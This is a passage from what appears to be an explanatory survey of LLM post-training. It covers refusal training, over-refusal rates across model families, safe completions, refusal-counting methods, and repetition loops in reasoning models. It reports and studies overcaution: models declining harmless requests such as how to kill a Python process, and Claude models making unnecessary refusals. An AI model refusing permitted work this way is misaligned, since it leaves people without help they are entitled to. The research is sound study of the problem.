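| Fixed statement, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 different statements, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, then statement | 60% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason that names the specific request | 80% | 5% |

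The most informative result is that "Thank you for asking!" caused almost as much over-refusal as the apology did, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Training on any fixed opening that appears only with harmful requests seems to make the model more likely to rely on a simple cue for when to use it. Reasons for refusing vary from request to request, so training on them is less likely to have this effect, especially when they mention what the user asked for.

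Training on reasons alone may make the model slightly less safe. The rate of harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%, but this is only four more answers because the set has 100 requests. On the larger AdvBench set, the rate stayed at 2%.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training answers whose prompts contained one chosen word. The share of harmless questions containing that word that the model answered fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot", from 64% to 52% for "steal", and from 80% to 70% for "drug". Kim and Kim conclude that each version mainly affected its own word, but the results for "money" don't fit. The model answered 60% of harmless "money" questions when trained without any refusal statements, 36% when the statement went with "money", and 42% when it went with any of the other four words. Most of that drop therefore didn't depend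 on the chosen word being "money". Each word was also tested with only 50 questions, so the drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, was a difference of three questions.

Harmless wording can also become a cue for refusal. A harmful request might begin with "Can you help me" or mention a filing cabinet, and the model may learn to associate these phrases with refusing. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to keep the setting but remove the harm. For instance, a request about stealing documents from an office became one about retrieving them legally. A Llama 3 model declined 4% of these harmless versions before safety training and 71% after training that gave harmless examples 80% of the weight. The rate after training was lower, at 45%, for versions whose wording was further from the original prompts.

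Similar wording can't be the whole explanation, though. In the main comparison, Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless examples, and the trained model declined 96% of a set of school math problems. These problems have little in common with requests for help with crimes, so the model seems to have learned to decline by default. Replacing the general instructions with 248 harmless examples based on the harmful prompts lowered the refusal rate on the math problems to 1%. The closer examples probably taught the model what separates a harmful request from a harmless one. But the model also answered more harmful requests, 8% instead of 1.4% on one test.

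Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to trace such side effects to single training examples. They fitted a simple statistical model to Llama 3.2 3B's refusals and estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change that model. Some examples had their largest effect on features they weren't meant to change. But this is weak evidence about Llama itself, because the statistical model classified only 69.6% of a mix of harmful and harmless prompts correctly, and always guessing the more common outcome would score 68%.

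### Why the first few tokens change most

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave two chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

They then measured where in an answer post-training had changed each model. Like Lin and colleagues, they compared the base and post-trained versions' predictions at each position $k$ of the same text, but they used prewritten answers and the same measure of distance as the KL penalty:

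$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{post}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{post}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer before position $k$. $D_k$ is zero if the two versions make the same prediction. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the base version gives the first a 10% chance and the post-trained version gives it 90%, $D_k$ is about 1.76. If the chances are 50% and 60%, $D_k$ is about 0.02.

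For both Llama and Gemma, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later in the answer. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary answers.

Qi and colleagues suggest why each training method teaches models to refuse from the first word. In SFT, the example refusals start that way because people don't naturally write answers that begin to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for answers it produces itself. Once it opens its answer to every harmful request with a refusal, it rarely produces any other kind of answer to those requests, so training has little left to correct.

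Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. With a different training method, the effect of safety training doesn't have to fade after the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly ordinary DPO and a version that trains in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training.

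### Do the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism?

Several studies have linked refusal to a direction in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Most covered only safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares safety refusals with refusals caused by missing knowledge.

They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One set might look like this (the examples are made up):

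| Prompt type | How can I find the phone number for... |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | the Royal Museum of Atlantis? |
| Answerable version | the British Museum? |
| Safety | the woman I saw on the bus? |
| Harmless version | the bus company? |

The study used Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a version of each trained further on both kinds of refusal. Son and colleagues kept only sets where all six models declined the two problem prompts and answered the other two, so the results don't cover borderline cases.

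A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers subtracted the activations $h_\ell$ for the answerable prompt from those for the missing-knowledge prompt, and averaged over all the sets:

$$d_\ell^{K} = \frac{1}{213}\sum_{i=1}^{213} \left[ h_\ell(x_i^{\text{missing}}) - h_\ell(x_i^{\text{answerable}}) \right]$$

They calculated a second direction, $d_\ell^{S}$, in the same way from the safety prompts and their harmless versions. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would usually have a similarity close to zero, so the two kinds of refusal seem to have a lot in common inside the model.

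The differences appeared mostly in the last few layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The rest distinguished words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues describe this as the model first committing to refuse and then specifying the grounds. That would explain why a model can give the same apology when asked about a museum that doesn't exist and when asked for a stranger's phone number.

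All these measurements come from the end of the prompt, so the "commitment" happens before the model writes the first word of its answer. The late split may look sharper than it is, because activations often grow larger in later layers and the measure doesn't correct for this.

The two kinds of refusal differ in how well a classifier trained on one works on the other. A simple classifier trained to tell the safety prompts from their harmless versions also sorted 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts sorted only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared part. Made-up names may also be an easy clue, which would explain why the knowledge classifier scored about 95% on its own kind of prompt but did poorly on the safety prompts.

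### OpenAI's change to safe completions

Recent safety training focuses more on what a model offers when it can't fully help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that OpenAI made with GPT-5.

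OpenAI trained its earlier models to either answer a request fully or refuse it. This works poorly when the purpose of a request is unclear. The new training allows a middle option. For example, if a user asks how thieves steal cars, the model can give a broad overview of common methods without working instructions. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still decline politely.

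In SFT, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer of this kind, and a refusal with a short reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ is a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. The helpfulness score also gives credit for useful alternatives and well-explained refusals. With made-up scores, the answers to the question about car theft might compare as follows:

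| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Broad overview with advice on protecting a car | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The stock refusal is safe, but it no longer earns much.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. An automatic grader rated the new version safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal gets 1 point on that scale and general safety advice gets 2, so adding such advice to every refusal would add a point.

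Human reviewers also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activities. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, and 87% of the old version's. They found the new version's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the old version's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy, so this is the best evidence that the change helped users.

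Safety improved more from o3 to GPT-5, by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so safe completions may account for only part of the improvement.

The new reward doesn't necessarily remove the old formula. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5 still opens with "Sorry" and "I can't help", then gives a reason and several alternatives.

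## How do refusal profiles differ between model families?

OpenAI's safe completions changed what its models offer when they can't fully help. Models also differ in which requests they decline. A model's refusal profile consists of the share of harmless requests it declines (over-refusal), the share of harmful requests it answers (harmful compliance), and the share it answers only in part. Each rate can vary by topic, so a full profile has separate figures for medicine, politics, computer security and so on.

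A single refusal rate hides most of this. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests (the figures are made up):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests declined | 2 | 40 |
| Harmful requests declined | 78 | 40 |
| Harmful requests partly answered | 15 | 10 |
| Harmful requests fully answered | 7 | 50 |
| All requests declined | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

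Models A and B both decline 40% of all requests, but Model A helps with nearly every harmless request and declines most of the harmful ones, while Model B declines both kinds equally often. The 40 harmless requests that Model B declines might all be about computer security, which would make it helpful to a cook but not to a network engineer.

A model can refuse many harmless prompts and still give harmful answers to harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in one test but gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Across all the models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03).

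### How researchers count refusals

XSTest and OR-Bench are two common sources of harmless prompts. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts that sound alarming, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. One of the safe prompts is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Llama 2 refused with the reply that it could not explain how to harm any living being, "including a Python process". OR-Bench is much larger, with roughly 80,000 harmless prompts that language models wrote to look toxic, in categories such as violence, privacy and deception.

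The simplest way to count refusals is to use a keyword list and count every reply that begins with a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This is quick and repeatable, but it misses refusals with unusual wording, and it counts a reply that begins "I'm sorry to hear that your cat is ill" as a refusal even if good advice follows. The list used in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) includes "no,", which could also begin a real answer to some of the study's prompts, such as those asking whether a certain kind of person would classify a pair of sentences in a certain way.

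A classifier trained on labelled replies can recognise more varied wording, but may fail on replies unlike its training examples. Many studies now use a language model as a judge, which reads both the request and the reply. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. The two judges' over-refusal rates for the tested models correlated almost perfectly (0.99), but their harmful compliance rates correlated much less (0.36). In one test, one judge labelled Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 0.11% of the harmful prompts as harmful, and the other labelled 1.12%.

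One of the researchers also checked 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those figures can't be right as described, because the researcher could agree with at most one judge on each reply, so the two counts can't add up to more than 50.

Studies also differ in how they treat partial answers. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, count an answer as a refusal if it does the task but adds moral advice. Al Hasan and Biswas's judges had to label every reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, so they had no category for partial answers.

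A published refusal rate may be calculated from the wrong total. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B declined 4.22% of XSTest's safe prompts, but their XSTest percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts only if they divided by all 450 prompts, safe and unsafe. In that case, the model declined 19 of the 250 safe prompts, or 7.6%.

### Are profiles stable within a family?

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behaviour varies less within a model family than between families, even across several generations and sizes. If so, testing one model would give a fair idea of how others in its family refuse.

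The results from Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues seem to contradict this. They gave 16 open models three classification tasks, with prompts that mentioned a persona such as "a Muslim person" or "a woman". When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, the refusal rate fell across Llama versions, from 87.36% for Llama-2-13B to 23.45% for Llama-3-8B and 0.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. In the Gemma family, it rose from 0.19% for the first 7B model to 13.18% for Gemma 2 9B.

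Several models appear in both studies, which makes it possible to compare the results. ToxiGen, one of the tests in the table, is a large set of machine-written statements about demographic groups, about half of them toxic. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Offensiveness ratings declined | Harmless ToxiGen prompts declined | Harmless OR-Bench prompts declined | Harmful OR-Bench prompts answered |
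|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 76.5 | 6.6 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | not tested | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | not tested | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Al Hasan and Biswas base their claim on ToxiGen, where they describe Llama's over-refusal as rising from 6.6% to 8.6%. They omit the 17.1% in between and the 2.0% for the 70B model. On OR-Bench, Llama's over-refusal fell from about 11% to 0.3%, similar to the fall that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found. The difference between families was also not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), partly because each family had so few models.

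The two studies do agree on how the smaller models compare. On all three measures of over-refusal, each of the 7B and 8B Llama models declined more harmless requests than any of the 7B Qwen models. This difference lasted for three generations, even as Llama's rates changed a lot. It disappeared in the largest models, and Llama went from answering none of the harmful OR-Bench prompts to answering 4.4%, while Qwen went from 4.3% to none.

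A family's earlier profile is therefore a reasonable first guess for the next model of similar size, but a poor guide to one several versions newer or much larger. All these models are from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't describe current versions.

Llama-2-7B declined 76.5% of requests in one study and about 10% or less in the other because the tasks were different. Rating offensiveness requires an opinion about an unpleasant text, and some models replied that they had no opinions or that such judgements were inappropriate. Based on the differences that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues report, Llama-2-13B still declined about 75% of the requests when the prompt didn't mention a persona, so the persona wasn't the main reason for Llama 2's refusals.

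### What predicts a refusal?

A model's size predicts little about how often it refuses. In the offensiveness task, the larger Qwen 1.5 model refused more often than the smaller one (17.3% against 0.4%), but in the Gemma 2 family the mid-sized model refused most often.

Post-training seems to matter much more. Al Hasan and Biswas's data include two models built on Qwen's 32B base model, one fine-tuned by DeepSeek on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and the other post-trained by Qwen. DeepSeek's model answered 15.7% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, while Qwen's answered none. Each declined fewer than 0.2% of the harmless ones. The difference must come from what each developer did to the shared base model.

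Personas and prompt wording strongly affect how often some models refuse. Averaged over all models and tasks, refusals were most common when the prompt mentioned a Black person (14.7%) or a White person (12.3%), and least common when it mentioned an able-bodied person (4.2%). Without a persona, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen-1.5-32B almost never refused to rate offensiveness.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that, across all the models together, the choice of model matters most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. But for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen-1.5-32B, wording mattered about as much as the persona. When the prompt left the answer format open, Gemma declined 39.7% of the offensiveness ratings and Qwen declined 52.0%, about three times their overall rates. About a third of the prompts had this open format, so the other two thirds, which told the model to answer only with a label, must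 have produced hardly any refusals.

Im and colleagues studied the effects of content and language by asking nine models to rewrite hate speech without the toxicity, which is a harmless request even though the text is harmful. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset. Mixtral had the lowest rate on one English dataset (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%), so a ranking of models from one dataset may not apply to the next. Texts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the data, texts about religion 1.49 times, and texts about gender and sex 0.81 times.

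Refusals were rarest in Chinese, though the Chinese texts came from a different dataset and may have been milder. Im and colleagues also translated English texts into Chinese, had them rewritten, and translated the results back, and the refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. This is better evidence that the language affects refusals, perhaps because the models had less safety training in Chinese.

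### Political requests

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. They based half on tweets that had been removed or withheld, and half on a list of topics that are sensitive in China, adapted to other countries. A model judge sorted the replies:

| Model | Declined | Partly answered |
|---|---|---|
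| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 25.8% | 22.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 19.1% | 9.3% |

The two smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B, are at opposite ends of the table, which is more evidence that size predicts little. Qwen 2.5 32B declined only 0.17% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but 38.7% of Yadav and colleagues' prompts. They had a language model rewrite the material to make the sensitive intent explicit, so some of their prompts may be harmful, and refusing those would not be a mistake.

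They therefore also reduced each prompt to its topics and asked whether the model could answer questions about them. Six of the models declined fewer than 12% of these questions. Yadav and colleagues report a refusal rate of 26.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and describe the model as actively applying censorship. However, that rate excludes the 87% of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Refusals made up only 3.5% of all its replies, which is weak evidence of censorship.

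### Do developers' written rules explain the differences?

Some developers write a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 400,000 requests that bring two values into conflict. In one, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

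Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. The study can't show whether the specifications caused these differences, because only OpenAI had a detailed public specification at the time.

Models that share a specification can also behave differently. Zhang and colleagues collected 26,295 requests on which five OpenAI models disagreed strongly. In a sample of the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed a check against OpenAI's specification 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. The researchers take this as a sign that some of the rules contradict each other or are too vague. The three models that did the checking agreed only moderately with each other, which fits that explanation but also makes the percentages less certain.

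Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed strongly on 9,245 requests, and these disagreements included many unnecessary refusals. So even models released together by the same developer can have different refusal profiles. The requests were designed to cause conflict, so the count doesn't show how often the models would disagree in ordinary use.

### Unanswerable questions

A model should also decline when it lacks the information to answer, and its record on harmful requests doesn't show how well it does this. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that come with a source text and introduced flaws such as contradictions, missing facts and false premises. The model had to answer if the flaw was slight, and otherwise decline and give the right reason. The models tested date from 2024 to mid-2025, so newer ones may do better.

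GPT-4o declined all but 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined over 60% of the answerable ones. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with a single source document, declining for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%. These scores understate how often models noticed a problem, because a refusal with the wrong reason counted as a failure.

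Models that wrongly declined fewer questions tended to miss more unanswerable ones (a correlation of −0.78). Al Hasan and Biswas found no such trade-off for harmful requests. This suggests that models differed mainly in caution on unanswerable questions, but also in how well they recognised harm in dangerous requests.

Model size had mixed effects here too. Llama's 70B model was about three times as accurate at declining as its 8B model, but Qwen models stayed below 17% accuracy at every size. Preference training helped more consistently. OLMo 2 models of every size declined more accurately after DPO than after SFT alone. Extra reasoning improved Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

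### Refusals that don't come from the model

Anthropic's own tests suggest that recent Claude models rarely decline harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes rates of 0.13% for Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as having one of the lowest rates of any recent model. Anthropic's tests use different prompts from OR-Bench, so these rates aren't comparable with the open models' rates.

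The trend also depends on the topic. Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, its coding tool, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 declined malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also declined more harmless ones.

Users of a product may see more refusals than these figures suggest, because a separate classifier can block a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. If the two respond differently to the same request about a virus under the same conditions, the safeguards are the likely cause.

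Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers will block some harmless requests, because it wants a wider safety margin for a more capable model. These classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely than Opus 5's to block a request. The model itself rarely declined harmless requests on sensitive topics when Anthropic tested it as Mythos 5.1.

The system prompt also changes the profile. The safety instructions in the Claude app improved how both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Testing through the API avoids these instructions but may not avoid the classifiers.

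## Why do outputs sometimes loop or drift off course?

Developers train models to refuse, but nobody deliberately trains a model to write the same sentence until it runs out of tokens. Outputs go off course in four main ways (the examples are made up):

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | The museum opens at nine. The museum opens at nine. The museum opens at nine. |
| Repeated idea | The museum opens at nine. Visitors can enter from nine o'clock. Before nine, the doors are closed. |
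| Drift | The museum opens at nine. Greek myth also has nine muses. Their father was Zeus. |
| Convergence | Two copies of a model start by discussing museums, and 50 messages later they are thanking each other for existing. |

A program can detect a verbatim loop, but recognising a repeated idea takes some judgement about meaning. An answer can also drift by switching languages partway through. Some developers discourage this with a small reward for staying in one language, which Lambert lists.

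### Why does a loop keep going?

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated sentences up to 100 times in a model's context and measured the probability of each copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further repetition, then levelled off. In a similar test, *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A", and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

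To copy a sentence, the model has to copy every token in it, so the probability of a full copy is the product of the token probabilities. For a sentence of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of copying each token | Probability of copying the sentence | Average number of further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 99 |

The last column assumes that the token probabilities stay the same. In practice they rise with each repetition, so a loop that continues past the first few repetitions can easily last until the token limit.

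Decoding settings can keep a model in a loop indefinitely. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the loop continues as long as each of its tokens is the most probable, even at a probability of 0.9. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 removes every alternative once each token in the loop has a probability of at least 0.95, so the loop continues then too.

A common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) explains why a limited penalty can fail. A token with probability $q = 0.999$ has log-odds, $\log(q/(1-q))$, of about 6.9. A penalty that subtracts 2 reduces these to 4.9, which still corresponds to a probability of 0.993. This is above the top-p threshold, so the loop continues. Penalties can also reduce accuracy. DRY, a penalty that grows with the length of the repeated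 text, lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 points.

People rarely repeat a whole sentence. In the Wikipedia articles that Xu and colleagues used, the rate of immediate sentence repetition was only 0.02%. A model trained on human writing can still loop, because once it has repeated itself, it is predicting what follows a repetition. Suppose one document in 1,000 repeats a sentence forever, and in the others each sentence has a 1% chance of being repeated. After one repetition, the chance of another is about 10%. After two it is 91%, and after three it is 99.9%. A model that matched this text perfectly would get stuck after repeating itself a few times.

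In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on artificial path-finding puzzles. When 0.1% of the training examples were loops, the model's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, that probability stayed roughly constant.

Speech models also repeat words that are already in their context. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) inserted the word "purple" into the context of two models that listen and talk at the same time. The more often the word appeared, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds.

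### What early research found

Researchers first studied loops in models that had no post-training. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times:

| Decoding method | Repetitive passages |
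|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 28.94% |
| 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-p, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at each step and picks the most probable one at the end, so, like greedy decoding, it favors likely text. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling reduces repetition because a random choice can break a loop, and because sampled sentences are less probable to begin with, which makes the model less likely to repeat them.

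Unrestricted sampling produced the least repetition, but its passages were often incoherent. One story about English-speaking unicorns turned into a story about Bolivian cattle. Holtzman and colleagues blame this on the tens of thousands of tokens that are individually very unlikely. If their combined probability is 5% at each step, a 200-token passage will contain about ten of them, and each one becomes part of the context for everything after it. Top-p sampling, which the paper introduced as nucleus sampling, removes most of these tokens.

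Researchers disagreed about whether decoding was the main cause of repetition. Holtzman and colleagues thought it was, because people avoid stating the obvious, so natural text is never the most probable text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective for giving repeats too much probability. When they trained a model to make repeats less likely, its greedy output became less repetitive and it predicted text as well as before. Pipis and colleagues cite a third explanation from *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), which found that models repeat themselves more when their training text is repetitive. All three explanations could be partly right, since decoding affects whether the first repetition occurs, and training affects what the model predicts after it.

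### What happens when a model runs out of facts?

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) argue that models fall back on repetition and invented facts when they lack knowledge. They prompted open models to list more items than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five, and labelled each answer as correct, invented or repeated.

The smaller Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, and the larger ones invented more. When the prompt didn't specify 25 answers, the average number of repeats still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as model size increased, while invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Models also shifted from repetition toward invention during pretraining, and usually with instruction tuning too. Llama 3 70B was an exception, giving fewer facts of every kind after tuning because it stopped early or changed the subject.

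Within a single list, the order was reversed. The models usually gave correct answers first, then invented some, and finally repeated earlier ones. This order is partly a result of how repeats were defined, because an answer counted as a repeat only if it had already appeared in the list, so the first answer could never be one.

Ivgi and colleagues also place degenerate text between repetition and invention. They use the term for text that follows a fixed pattern with small changes, such as one sentence repeated with a new name each time. The evidence for this placement is weaker because the counts that compare models have no category for degenerate text. They measured it only within single outputs, by dividing the number of different tokens by the length. In biographies by the weaker models, this ratio fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, while Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically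 scored 0.7 to 0.8.

Raising the temperature made Pythia-12B repeat itself less, but the model also made up more information and gave fewer correct answers. Readers can see a loop immediately but may miss false information, so a higher temperature may do more harm than good for factual questions.

### Why do reasoning models loop?

According to Pipis and colleagues, loops became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, then returned with reasoning models. The training text for these models includes many steps that go back over earlier ones, such as checking a result or starting again. Pipis and colleagues tested open models on AIME competition problems and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, some of the rates were:

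| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B (OpenThinker3's teacher) | 4% |

Hard problems caused more loops than easy ones (51% versus 13% for OpenThinker3-1.5B). The loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that this is one reason model providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1.

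Sampling seems to work less well against repeated ideas. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems and counted how many kept returning to a line of reasoning that the model had already rejected:

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Greedy | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| 7B | 52% | 38% |
| 14B | 44% | 28% |

These rates cover only failed attempts, so they aren't comparable with those of Pipis and colleagues. But even with sampling, more than a quarter of the failures at every size looped.

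OpenThinker3 was trained on QwQ-32B's answers. If it had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly, it would loop just as often, so the difference must come from errors in learning. Pipis and colleagues used their path-finding puzzles to find out which errors could cause loops.

One possible cause is that the useful next step is harder to learn than going back. Suppose the teacher takes the useful step 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. A student that can't tell the useful step from four others will divide the 70% equally, giving each of the five 14%. Returning to the start is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding keeps returning. In general, this happens when

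$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

where $p$ is the probability of going back and $n$ is the number of steps the student can't tell apart. The small model did loop on these puzzles and solved only 5.5% with greedy decoding, while random guessing would solve 20%. On an easier version with shorter paths, the loops almost disappeared.

Small errors can also cause loops if they persist. In another version of the puzzle, the teacher chose among five paths at random. The model learned to give some paths slightly higher probabilities than others, and its top-ranked path stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the fork. With greedy decoding, it kept taking the same path and solved 44% of the puzzles, compared with about 99% with sampling. The second-ranked path also stayed the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes that path, so the model can't simply have been copying its earlier decisions.

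A higher temperature fixes the second problem better than the first. At temperature 1, a model trained on walks that sometimes took other paths still produced responses 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's when the useful step was hard to learn.

There is less evidence that these causes operate in real reasoning models. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B restated the same fact several times before getting stuck on a single sentence. When QwQ-32B continued from just before that point, it made progress. This fits the first explanation but is only one case. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar trap, in which a statement the model has written becomes a reason to write it again. It reports severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, including closed ones.

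### Where do long conversations end up?

In a long conversation, a model can gradually lose track of relevant information from earlier turns. *Drift No More?* (2025) calls this context drift, and its mathematical model predicts that the drift levels off.

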